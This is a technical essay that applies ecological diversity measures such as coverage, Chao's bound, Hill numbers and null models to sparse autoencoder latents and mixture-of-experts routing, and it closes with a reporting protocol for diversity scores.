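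Ecologists measure a sample's completeness by its coverage, the share of the whole community that belongs to species already seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate coverage while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If we remove each individual from the sample in turn, its species will be missing from the rest only if it was seen exactly once. The proportion of such individuals is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next individual will belong to a new species, and coverage is roughly one minus that proportion.

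Chao and Jost's data include beetle counts from two forest sites at Osa in Costa Rica. The counts give quite different comparisons depending on the method:

| | Second-growth forest | Old-growth forest |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles collected | 976 | 237 |
| Species seen | 140 | 112 |
| Species seen once | 70 | 84 |
| Expected species in 237 beetles | 70 | 112 |
| Estimated coverage | 93% | 65% |
| Expected species at 65% coverage | 31 | 112 |

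The second-growth forest looks richer in the raw counts, but the old-growth forest has 1.6 times as many species at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage. The 3.6 ratio applies only at 65 per cent coverage, and curves plotted against coverage can cross too.

We can estimate the share of unseen species without knowing how many there are. Lee and Böhme (2024) show in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the expected share at a given sample size depends almost entirely on how many species appear once, twice, three times and so on in a sample of that size. The influence of anything else shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

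### Latents as incidences

Many latents can fire on the same token, whereas a beetle belongs to only one species. Latent activations are therefore the same kind of data that ecologists have when they record which species appear in each trap without counting individuals. Ecologists call these records incidences and treat each trap as a sampling unit. For latents, the sampling unit is the token.

Suppose 900 latents fire in 2,000 tokens. Of these, 300 fire on one token only and 100 on exactly two, and there are 40,000 firings in all, or 20 per token. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive a lower bound for the number of unseen types in a way that applies directly to this example:

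1. The expected number of new latents on the next token is about 300/2,000, or 0.15. This equals the number of unseen latents multiplied by their average firing probability.
2. The latents that fired once have an average firing probability of about (2 × 100)/(1,999 × 300), or one in 3,000 tokens.
3. Unseen latents are presumably no more frequent than that, so there must be at least 0.15 × 3,000, or 450, of them.

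In general, with T tokens, Q₁ latents that fire on one token and Q₂ that fire on two,

unseen latents ≥ ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

The total is therefore at least 1,350, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1,229 to 1,514. The bound is close to the true number if the unseen latents are about as rare as those seen once. Variation in frequency among the common latents does not affect this, because those latents provide almost no information about how many are unseen.

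Coverage for incidences is the share of all firings that belongs to latents already seen. With U firings in all, its estimate is

1 − (Q₁/U) × (T − 1)Q₁ / ((T − 1)Q₁ + 2Q₂)

which gives 99.25 per cent. A third of the 1,350 latents are missing from the sample, but together they account for less than 1 per cent of firings. A researcher who wants to describe typical activity could stop here, while one who wants a complete list has a long way to go. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, finding 95 per cent of the 1,350 would take about 5,700 more tokens, and finding all of them about 27,000.

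The first step of this argument has firm support. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* that when each observation can show several features, the error of an estimate like 300/2,000 shrinks with sample size about as fast as any estimate's can.

Treating the 40,000 firings as separate draws would give almost the same bound and coverage here. But it would be wrong for rarefaction, because all the latents that fire on a token are included in or left out of a smaller sample together. Chao and colleagues also define Hill numbers for incidences, dividing each type's incidence probability by the sum of these probabilities over all types. This weights latents by how often they fire and ignores how strongly they fire.

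### How far to trust the lower bound

Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, argue that nobody can determine the number of species in a community from a sample without making unsupported assumptions about the rarest ones. They took a soil sample of 26,079 microbes from 2,880 species and constructed three communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species. In all three, the rare species together made up 0.5 per cent of the microbes, and it was impossible to tell from the sample how many rare species there were.

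Chao's estimator can rank communities backwards. Haegeman and colleagues simulated two communities, one with 20 times as many species as the other, and the estimator gave the poorer community about ten times as many species as the richer one. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the estimator gives a lower bound, which can be far below the true number. A higher bound is therefore only weak evidence that a community is richer. Haegeman and colleagues recommend comparing effective numbers at q = 1 and q = 2, which they could estimate reliably in both simulated and real samples.

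Researchers who study networks have two advantages here. The dictionary size is an upper limit, so if the example used a dictionary of 16,384 latents, between 1,350 and 16,384 can fire. Researchers can also easily collect more text to check a prediction. For example, Chao and Colwell's formula predicts that another 2,000 tokens would raise the number of latents seen from 900 to about 1,119, and a researcher can run those tokens and count. Chao and Colwell advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

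### Rare latents and dead ones

In the same example, 15,484 latents don't fire in the sample. At least 450 of them are probably rare rather than dead (never firing on any text). The sample doesn't show which ones these are, or how many of the rest are dead.

Studies define dead latents by different tests. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts those that never fire in its evaluation set. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) checks whether each latent has fired in the preceding ten million tokens, and found that fewer than 0.025 per cent had not. A latent that fires with probability p stays silent for T tokens with probability (1 − p)^T, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/T. This gives a rough limit on what each test can detect:

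| Tokens examined | Frequency at which a latent still has a 5% chance of staying silent |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

A study that reports the percentage of dead latents therefore needs to say how many tokens it examined.

Some rare latents are worth keeping. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle beneath the lungs). It fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its label was among the most accurate in the study, with an F1 of 0.97. With only 2,000 samples, it would have a 53 per cent chance of never firing.

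Stray firings cause the opposite error. If 100 of the 300 latents that fired once did so by accident, leaving them out would reduce the bound on unseen latents from 450 to 200. The bound depends on the square of the number of latents that fired once, so a researcher should check how much it changes when the threshold for counting a latent as active is raised slightly. *SynthSAEBench* would be good for testing these estimators because its data come from 16,384 artificial features with known firing probabilities.

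### Correlated text

These formulas assume that the sampling units are random and independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. A latent for chess might fire 30 times in one chess article and never again in the sample. Counting tokens makes it look fairly common, although the sample contains only one article that could have activated it. A sample with many such latents has too few that fire exactly once, so the formulas overestimate coverage and usually underestimate the number of unseen latents.

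One solution is to take a single token from each of many documents, and another is to treat each document as a sampling unit and count how many documents each latent fires in. The chess latent then counts as seen once. Chao and Colwell note that the lower bound still holds when species cluster in space, as long as the sampling units are chosen at random.

Latents that tend to fire together are a smaller problem. They don't change the expected counts, but the confidence interval of 1,229 to 1,514 is probably too narrow because it assumes that latents fire independently. Resampling whole documents many times and recalculating the bound each time would give a more realistic interval.

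The formulas also assume that the sample is a small part of the text of interest. If the 2,000 tokens were half of a fixed test set of 4,000, Chao and Colwell's formula for sampling without replacement would give an estimate of at least 180 unseen latents instead of 450, because it counts only latents that fire somewhere in that set. Either way, the estimate applies only to the kind of text sampled. We would learn little from 2,000 tokens of news about how many latents would fire on computer code.

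### Dictionary size

Enough text can reveal every latent that fires in a given dictionary, but a larger dictionary may divide the same activity more finely, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. By the doubling property, splitting every latent evenly in two would double the effective number.

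Bereska and colleagues compare counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether their count of effective features would keep growing with dictionary size, they trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on sparse parity, the task of determining whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned three such tasks with four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. Bereska and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, from half to 16 times the number of neurons, and varied the penalty on total activation.

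| Penalty | Effective features as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keep increasing at every size tested |
| 0.1 or more | Level off |
| 10 | Almost entirely suppressed |

They conclude that with an adequate penalty the count reflects the network's own structure, and that the growth at 0.01 comes from splitting. The levelling off is encouraging, but a strong enough penalty will limit the count whether or not the features found are the right ones, and the result at 10 shows that the penalty can be too strong. On sparse parity, the known tasks help to show which penalties are reasonable, a check that isn't available for a language model.

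*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why splitting can come from the autoencoder alone. If a dictionary had one latent for all punctuation and another for commas, the comma latent would fire only when the punctuation latent did. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains such a pair. The training objective therefore favours separate latents for commas and for other punctuation, even if the network represents both punctuation in general and commas in particular. A similarity matrix partly corrects for this, but only if the separate latents have similar directions.

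### Whether dictionaries of different sizes agree

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one. The larger dictionaries had a similar number of broad features but more narrow ones. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) used a stricter test, counting features as matched only if their cosine similarity was above 0.9. It found that a larger dictionary recovered over 80 per cent of a smaller one's features in early layers, but only 55 to 65 per cent in other layers.

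Dictionaries of different sizes thus agree on many of their broader features, but this agreement is little evidence about richness. Even if all 4,096 directions survived, they would make up only 3 per cent of the largest dictionary. If the added latents are mostly rare, effective numbers at q = 2 should change less with dictionary size than richness does, just as they change less with sample size. None of these studies tests this prediction directly.

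New latents don't necessarily represent new concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. At that rate, going from 10,000 latents to 20,000 would add about 6,700 concepts.

Some apparent disagreement between dictionaries comes from latents that rarely fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two types of dictionary of the same size. Latents found in only one of them had median firing rates of 0.8 to 1 per cent, against 2.5 per cent or more for shared latents. Much of the apparent novelty disappeared in comparisons between latents with similar firing rates. Random variation between training runs also matters, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that it increases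 with dictionary size. A comparison across sizes therefore needs several runs at each size.

No dictionary size is the obvious one to standardize on. *SAEBench* (2025) tested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The larger ones generally reconstructed the model's activity better and had latents that were easier to label. But in most designs they also had more absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire in cases that a more specialized one handles. *Med-SegLens* (2026) preferred the middle of three sizes for a medical image model because the largest had many more dead latents.

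### Reporting a curve over scales

Ecologists face two similar choices of scale. The first is how large an area to sample. A larger area contains more individuals and often new habitats too, so Hurlbert distinguished the number of species in a given area from the number among a given number of individuals. For a network, the closest equivalent to area is the range of text, since adding computer code to a sample of news adds a new kind of text as well as more tokens. The second choice is how finely to classify. Haegeman and colleagues explain that microbiologists often count two microbes as one species if a particular gene is at least 97 per cent identical. A stricter cut-off would give more species from the same soil, much as a larger dictionary gives more latents from the same layer.

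Neither choice has a correct value, so a single count needs its scale stated. A curve showing how the count changes with scale is more informative. For example, a researcher could train dictionaries of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 latents and plot the effective numbers at q = 0, 1 and 2 against size. If doubling the dictionary raises the effective number at q = 1 from 1,000 to 1,050, the count has nearly levelled off. If it rises to 2,000, splitting alone could explain the increase. A ranking of two models that holds at every size is much stronger evidence than a ranking at a single size.

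Other settings can distort comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the number of latents active at once rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. *SAEBench* trained every size on the same amount of data, so the larger dictionaries had fewer examples per latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found a smaller percentage of specialized latents in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, but suggests that this may be partly because Llama's dictionary was twice as large.

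Larger dictionaries also need more text, because when a feature is split among several latents, each one fires less often. *Many Are My Names* (2026) assumes that a feature typically splits among two or three latents, so a feature present in every sample may appear as latents that each fire in only about 40 per cent of them. Suppose every latent fires on one token in 1,000, and a larger dictionary splits each into two that fire on one token in 2,000. In 2,000 tokens, a researcher would see 86 per cent of the original latents but only 63 per cent of the split ones. The observed number of latents would rise by 46 per cent, although the true number had doubled. Comparing dictionaries at equal coverage, with more tokens for the larger ones, avoids most of this error.

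## Testing whether a diversity score predicts anything

A diversity score can have no bearing on how a network works, even when the researcher has chosen sensible types, weights and an order, and corrected for sampling. The researcher can find out whether it does only by testing the score against something else.

### Recovering planted structure

One way to test a score is to build a network in which the right answer is known and check whether the score matches it. Bereska and colleagues did this with toy models for effective features. To test scores for experts, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages that mostly use different scripts, such as German, Korean, Thai and Arabic. The models had one layer of 32 experts and sent each token to four of them, so the ideal division gives each language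 four experts of its own.

Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token. They counted a token as language-specific only if it was in the half that the classifier guessed correctly with the most confidence. A reference router sent those tokens to their language's four experts and could route the rest anywhere. It reached a lower loss than any fully learned router, which supports using it as the standard.

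They score a learned router in two ways:

purity = (1/E) × Σ (share of expert i's tokens that come from its commonest language)

utilization = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E)

where E is the number of experts and fᵢ is expert i's share of all tokens. Purity is 1 if every expert serves a single language and about 1/8 if the router ignores language. The paper gives 1/32 as the minimum, but the commonest of eight languages can't make up less than an eighth of an expert's tokens.

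Purity can be high even when most experts are barely used. Suppose four experts handle nearly all the tokens in every language, and each of the other 28 gets a few tokens from one language. Purity is (4 × 0.125 + 28)/32, or 0.89, but utilization is only about 0.125. Even a perfect result on both would not show whether the four experts that specialize in German do different things, because the test has no planted structure within a language.

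Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions that differed in the method they used to balance the load, how strongly they applied it, and how much text they balanced over. A score combining purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss, so versions with higher scores tended to predict text better. When the same 98 versions were trained on Dolma3, an ordinary mix of training text, the correlation between the original scores and the new losses was only −0.28.

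They conclude that loss on an ordinary mix is too noisy at this size to tell good routers from bad ones. Another possibility is that scores from eight cleanly separated languages are of little use for predicting results on ordinary text. A larger experiment gives their conclusion some support. In models with 9.6 billion parameters trained on Dolma3, balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss while utilization stayed at about 0.96. Better specialization is a likely cause, but Dolma3 has no reference domains for measuring purity.

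### Comparing rival scores

If several scores measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates several diversity scores for five large models, using nine datasets from fields such as medicine, law and code. Its specialization score is the divergence between a model's use of its experts in one field and perfectly even use. Isolation is one minus the average cosine similarity between expert use in one field and in the others. Effective rank estimates how many independent patterns of expert use the layers contain, as a fraction of the maximum. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, and its last column converts effective rank back to a number of patterns.

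| Model | Specialization | Isolation | Effective rank | Rank before dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 28 |

Specialization and isolation both separate the Qwen models from the other two. Effective rank, divided by its maximum, puts Qwen3-235B last by a wide margin, which Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute to redundant experts. But the maximum is the number of layers, which is 94 in Qwen3-235B and 48 in the smaller Qwen models. Without the division, Qwen3-235B ranks above both smaller models.

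Effective rank has a more basic fault. It compares expert 5 in one layer with expert 5 in the next, although the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose two layers have two experts each, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both layers. The effective rank is 1. If we swap the numbers of the experts in the second layer, the effective rank rises to 1.98, although the model is the same. Renumbering the components and checking whether the score changes is a quick test for any diversity score.

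The specialization score does not correct for how often the router picks each expert overall, so a router that picked the same few experts for all text would look specialized in every field.

Another score, routing stiffness, fell by about half each time the sample doubled, from 0.0000399 with 500 samples to 0.0000200 with 1,000 and 0.0000100 with 2,000. The score therefore mostly reflects the sample size, though Wang, Lu and colleagues describe this pattern as convergence.

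Correlations with accuracy were mixed and came from only three models and four benchmarks. The paper calls specialization necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Its own figures make "necessary" hard to defend, since GLM-4.6 has less than half the specialization of Qwen3-235B but scored higher on a mathematics competition (93.9 per cent to 81.5) and a coding test (82.8 to 74.1).

### Agreement with an independent measure

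Agreement between two scores is more convincing when they use different evidence. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that holds the rest of the network fixed, makes small changes to one head's weights, and records how much the loss rises. It therefore uses different evidence from scores that compare heads' attention patterns or outputs.

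The definition uses the volume of nearby weight settings that keep the loss within t of its current value:

coefficient = −log₂ (volume at t/2 ÷ volume at t), as t approaches zero

Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance in four directions and stays flat in all others. Halving t divides the allowed range in each of the four directions by √2, so the volume falls to a quarter and the coefficient is 2. A higher coefficient means the head's weights must meet more constraints, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues interpret as greater complexity.

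They tracked the coefficient through the training of a small two-layer model that had attention heads but no neurons. Separately, they sorted the heads by behaviour into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorize common short sequences. Automatically clustering the coefficient's curves over training produced the same groups. The final values alone were not enough to cluster the heads with confidence, so a score computed only on the finished model may miss differences that are visible in its training history.

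The coefficients also depended on the text used to calculate them. Two induction heads finished with almost identical coefficients, but recalculating them on computer code gave one head a clearly higher value. Removing each head in turn confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters.

A researcher could test a similarity measure by checking whether heads that it rates as very different also have different training curves. Agreement would be good evidence for the measure, but disagreement would be harder to interpret because two heads can do different jobs of equal complexity. Also, nobody knows the true coefficients in a transformer, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

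### Shuffling the labels

Ecologists often ask what score a network would get if its species had no preferences. To find out, Blüthgen and colleagues assign visits at random while keeping the total for each insect and each plant fixed. In these random networks, H2′ stays close to zero at almost any sample size. Connectance, the share of possible pairs that occur at least once, rises with the number of visits, so a connectance value is hard to interpret without a random network of the same size for comparison.

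The same method works for experts. We keep the number of tokens per expert and per subject fixed, shuffle the subject labels among the tokens, and recalculate the score many times. Suppose 64 equally used experts process 10,000 tokens from 50 equally common subjects. Shuffling gives a mutual information of about 0.17 nats, or 1.2 distinct experts, even though expert and subject are unrelated. A measured value of 1.25 would be only slightly above chance. With a million tokens, the value expected by chance falls to about 1.002.

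The result of comparing a real network with shuffled ones depends on what the shuffle leaves unchanged. *Geographical variation in the heterogeneity of mutualistic networks* keeps the species' totals fixed. *Conserving diversity in Irish plant–pollinator networks* keeps connectance constant and reports how many standard deviations the real network is from the average of 1,000 random ones.

Tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up this resemblance, which makes almost any real network look specialized. Moving subject labels between whole documents of equal length preserves it, which gives a stricter test. *DBES* reports that in about 3 per cent of five-token windows in Qwen3-235B, at least one expert stays active throughout. This is 32 times the chance baseline, but that baseline has the same problem as token shuffling because it treats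 neighbouring tokens as independent.

Null models can also show that a pattern is weak evidence for its usual explanation. Plant–pollinator networks usually have many specialists and a few generalists, and ecologists often took this as a sign of ecological or evolutionary constraints. Williams (2011), in *Biology, Methodology or Chance?*, tested a null model that used only the numbers of species and links. Williams could not reject it for 159 of 230 distributions from 115 networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them, spread their seeds or eat them. The pattern alone is therefore no evidence for anything more than chance, though this doesn't prove that chance produced it. The same caution applies to uneven use of experts or latents.

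### Whether more diversity means better function

A score can pass all these tests and still be unrelated to performance. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models to recognize four emotions from text, speech and motion capture. A router divided each recording among seven experts. One version of the model combined the three inputs with a weighted sum, while in the other, each input first attended to the other two.

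| Measure | Weighted sum | With attention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized routing entropy | 0.241 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
| Effective experts | 1.88 | 3.25 | 0.046 |
| Accuracy (%) | 66.51 | 67.79 | 0.646 |

The model used many more experts, but accuracy hardly changed. Among the weighted-sum runs, the one with the fewest effective experts (1.53) had the highest accuracy (71.58 per cent). Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned complementary functions, so spreading the work among them did not help.

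The study can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −4.7 to +7.3 points, and accuracy varied by 13 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The routing figures come from three runs per version and the accuracy figures from six. The attention step also changed the information reaching the experts and added parameters, so the experiment did not vary diversity alone.

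The effective number here measures how many experts handle a typical recording, not how much the experts differ. It would be 1 whether each emotion had its own expert or all four emotions shared one. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz show, for one run of each version, that the second version matched emotions to experts more distinctly, but readers could not infer this from the rise in the effective number from 1.88 to 3.25. Those figures are averages of the effective numbers for individual recordings. Averaging the entropies first, as Jost recommends, gives about 1.6 and 2.8.

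#### Evidence from ecosystems

Ecologists have much more evidence on this question, and in experiments the link is usually positive. *Biodiversity loss reduces global terrestrial carbon storage* uses a meta-analysis of 374 experiments, mostly on land plants, in which

biomass = a × richness^0.26

and a is the average biomass with a single species. Doubling the number of species raises biomass by about 20 per cent, and halving it lowers biomass by about 16 per cent. Each added species contributes less than the one before, as Ricotta and Feoli would expect.

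The link between diversity and function depends on the setting and on which function ecologists measure. Tylianakis, Rand and colleagues (2008) argue in *Resource Heterogeneity Moderates the Biodiversity-Function Relationship in Real World Ecosystems* that species can benefit from dividing up resources only where those resources vary. The seven experts, with four emotions and fewer than 4,000 training examples, may have had too little to divide. In *Frequency of disturbance alters diversity, function, and underlying assembly mechanisms*, a study of bacteria in sludge, the same effective number at q = 2 was higher when biomass was higher but lower when more organic carbon was removed. A network's diversity score could similarly rise with accuracy on one task and fall with accuracy on another.

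How well a diversity score predicts function also depends on the weight it gives to rare species. Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2022), in *Biodiversity-ecosystem function relationships change in sign and magnitude*, examined 39 datasets on bee pollination, reef fish biomass and tropical tree biomass. For each dataset, they calculated Hill numbers over a wide range of orders q (expressed in the paper as ℓ = 1 − q) and correlated them with total function across sites.

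| Order q | Link with function |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | Most often the strongest, mean R² 0.445 |
| 0 (richness) | Mean R² 0.381 |
| 1 and 2 | Mean correlation not significantly different from zero |

R² is the share of the variation in function that the diversity measure accounts for. The usual orders of 1 and 2 predicted function poorly. In most datasets the link was strongest at order 0 (richness) or just below it, and in 11 of the 39 it was strongest at orders below −4, which give rare species far more weight than richness does.

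A Hill number with a negative order is an odd measure of diversity because less even communities score higher. At q = −0.5, two species with equal shares count as 2, but shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2.6, which is more than the number of species. As q becomes more negative, the result approaches one divided by the smallest share, which is N if the rarest species appears once among N individuals. Roswell and colleagues recognize that such measures partly count individuals, and the functions they studied are totals that grow with the number of individuals. *Species abundances surpass richness effects in the biodiversity-ecosystem function relationship*, a study of marine fish that also varies q, emphasizes abundance too.

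This makes q = −0.5 a poor choice for latents, because the researcher decides how many tokens to run. The more useful lesson is to calculate the correlation between diversity and performance at several orders instead of assuming one. Anyone who then picks the order with the strongest correlation should test it on new data, since the best of many correlations will look strong partly by luck.

#### Diversity or one good species

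A varied community may do well because its species complement each other, or only because it's more likely to include one very productive species. Huston raised the second possibility in 1997. Loreau and Hector (2019), in *Not even wrong*, defend a method they proposed in 2001 that splits the benefit into a complementarity effect and a selection effect:

benefit = N × mean(Δ) × mean(M) + N × cov(Δ, M)

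Here N is the number of species and M is a species' yield when grown alone. Δ is the species' observed yield in the mixture as a fraction of M, minus the expected fraction. The covariance in the second term is positive when species that yield more alone also tend to have a larger Δ.

| Species | Yield alone | Expected in an equal mixture | Observed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 70 | 0.2 |
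| B | 50 | 25 | 20 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 75 | 90 | |

The benefit is 15. Complementarity accounts for 7.5 of it (2 × 0.05 × 75), and selection accounts for the other 7.5, because species A does well at B's expense.

Pillai and Gouhier objected in 2019 that researchers should first subtract the benefit expected from species coexisting at all, which they estimate from competition between pairs. Loreau and Hector reply that diversity cannot exist without coexistence, so subtracting all the effects of coexistence would leave nothing to measure. Their reply is convincing if the question is whether a mixture does better than a single species. They accept that subtracting pairwise effects instead tests whether interactions among three or more species matter.

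Both baselines could be useful for networks. To test whether variety helps, researchers could compare a varied set of experts with a separately trained single-expert model of similar size. To test for groups of three or more heads that can substitute for one another, they could compare the damage from removing several heads together with the damage predicted from removing them singly and in pairs. It would be unfair to estimate how well an expert works alone by sending it every token, because it never learned to handle most of them.

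### Rewarding diversity in training

Adding a diversity score to the training objective is risky because more diversity does not reliably mean better performance. Training will raise the score in the easiest way available, which may have nothing to do with the score's purpose.

A model can satisfy some diversity penalties by making its experts' outputs tiny. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) warns of this problem in an earlier method. If the penalty is the squared dot product of two outputs, shrinking both to a tenth of their size reduces it by a factor of 10,000 without changing their directions. Using cosines prevents this shortcut. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding their specialization score during training, but that score is highest when the same few experts handle every token, which is called routing collapse. They pair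 the reward with a balancing penalty, which has to counteract this push toward collapse.

The score may also fail to move in the intended direction. In *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a penalty intended to make the experts' weights less alike increased their overlap by up to 114 per cent. The loss improved by 0.9 per cent on one dataset and worsened by 0.9 per cent on another. Overlap in weights was not significantly correlated with overlap in activity (−0.29), though there were only seven data points.

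Other results are more encouraging. *Function Over Form* (2026) tested a routing loss designed to make experts functionally distinct. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters, this loss did best on all seven metrics. In a smaller model, it did worse than a standard balancing method when there were 32 experts, but better when there were 64 or 128. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026), rewarding several routers for choosing uncorrelated experts improved their combined performance. The experts became more accurate individually but only sometimes more diverse, so the reward seems to have worked partly for reasons other than diversity.

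Wang, Lu and colleagues report the largest gain. They fine-tuned a model on medical and legal text, adding a routing term that encouraged it to use the experts their scores had picked out, and accuracy in those fields rose from 66 to 94.48 per cent. They call this an absolute gain of 42.8 per cent, but it is 28.5 percentage points. They don't report results for the same fine-tuning without the routing term, so much of the gain may come from the extra medical and legal text.

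A study that trains for diversity needs evidence from measures outside the training objective. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026), for example, checks that expert outputs have not shrunk towards zero and that the busiest expert handles only 27 to 31 per cent of tokens, close to the 25 per cent expected from even routing. It also tests whether other experts can do the work of those that are removed or replaced.

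### A reporting protocol

1. **Question:** State whether the score measures breadth, evenness, difference or replaceability, and what decision depends on it.
2. **Types and weights:** Say what counts as one type and whether its share comes from frequency, output size or the effect of removing it.
3. **Order:** Give effective numbers at q = 0, 1 and 2, and explain which order suits the question.
4. **Similarity:** Name the similarity measure, its scale and the treatment of negative values, or state that the score treats all types as wholly distinct.
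5. **Comparison group:** Report variety within components, difference between them and variety in the pool, along with the base rate.
6. **Sample and scale:** Give the number of tokens, documents and training runs, the estimated coverage and, for latents, the dictionary size.
7. **Validation:** Show that the score recovers planted structure or predicts a result that played no part in choosing or training for it, with a confidence interval.
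8. **Null result:** Report the score after shuffling, what the shuffle kept fixed and how far the real score lies from the shuffled ones.
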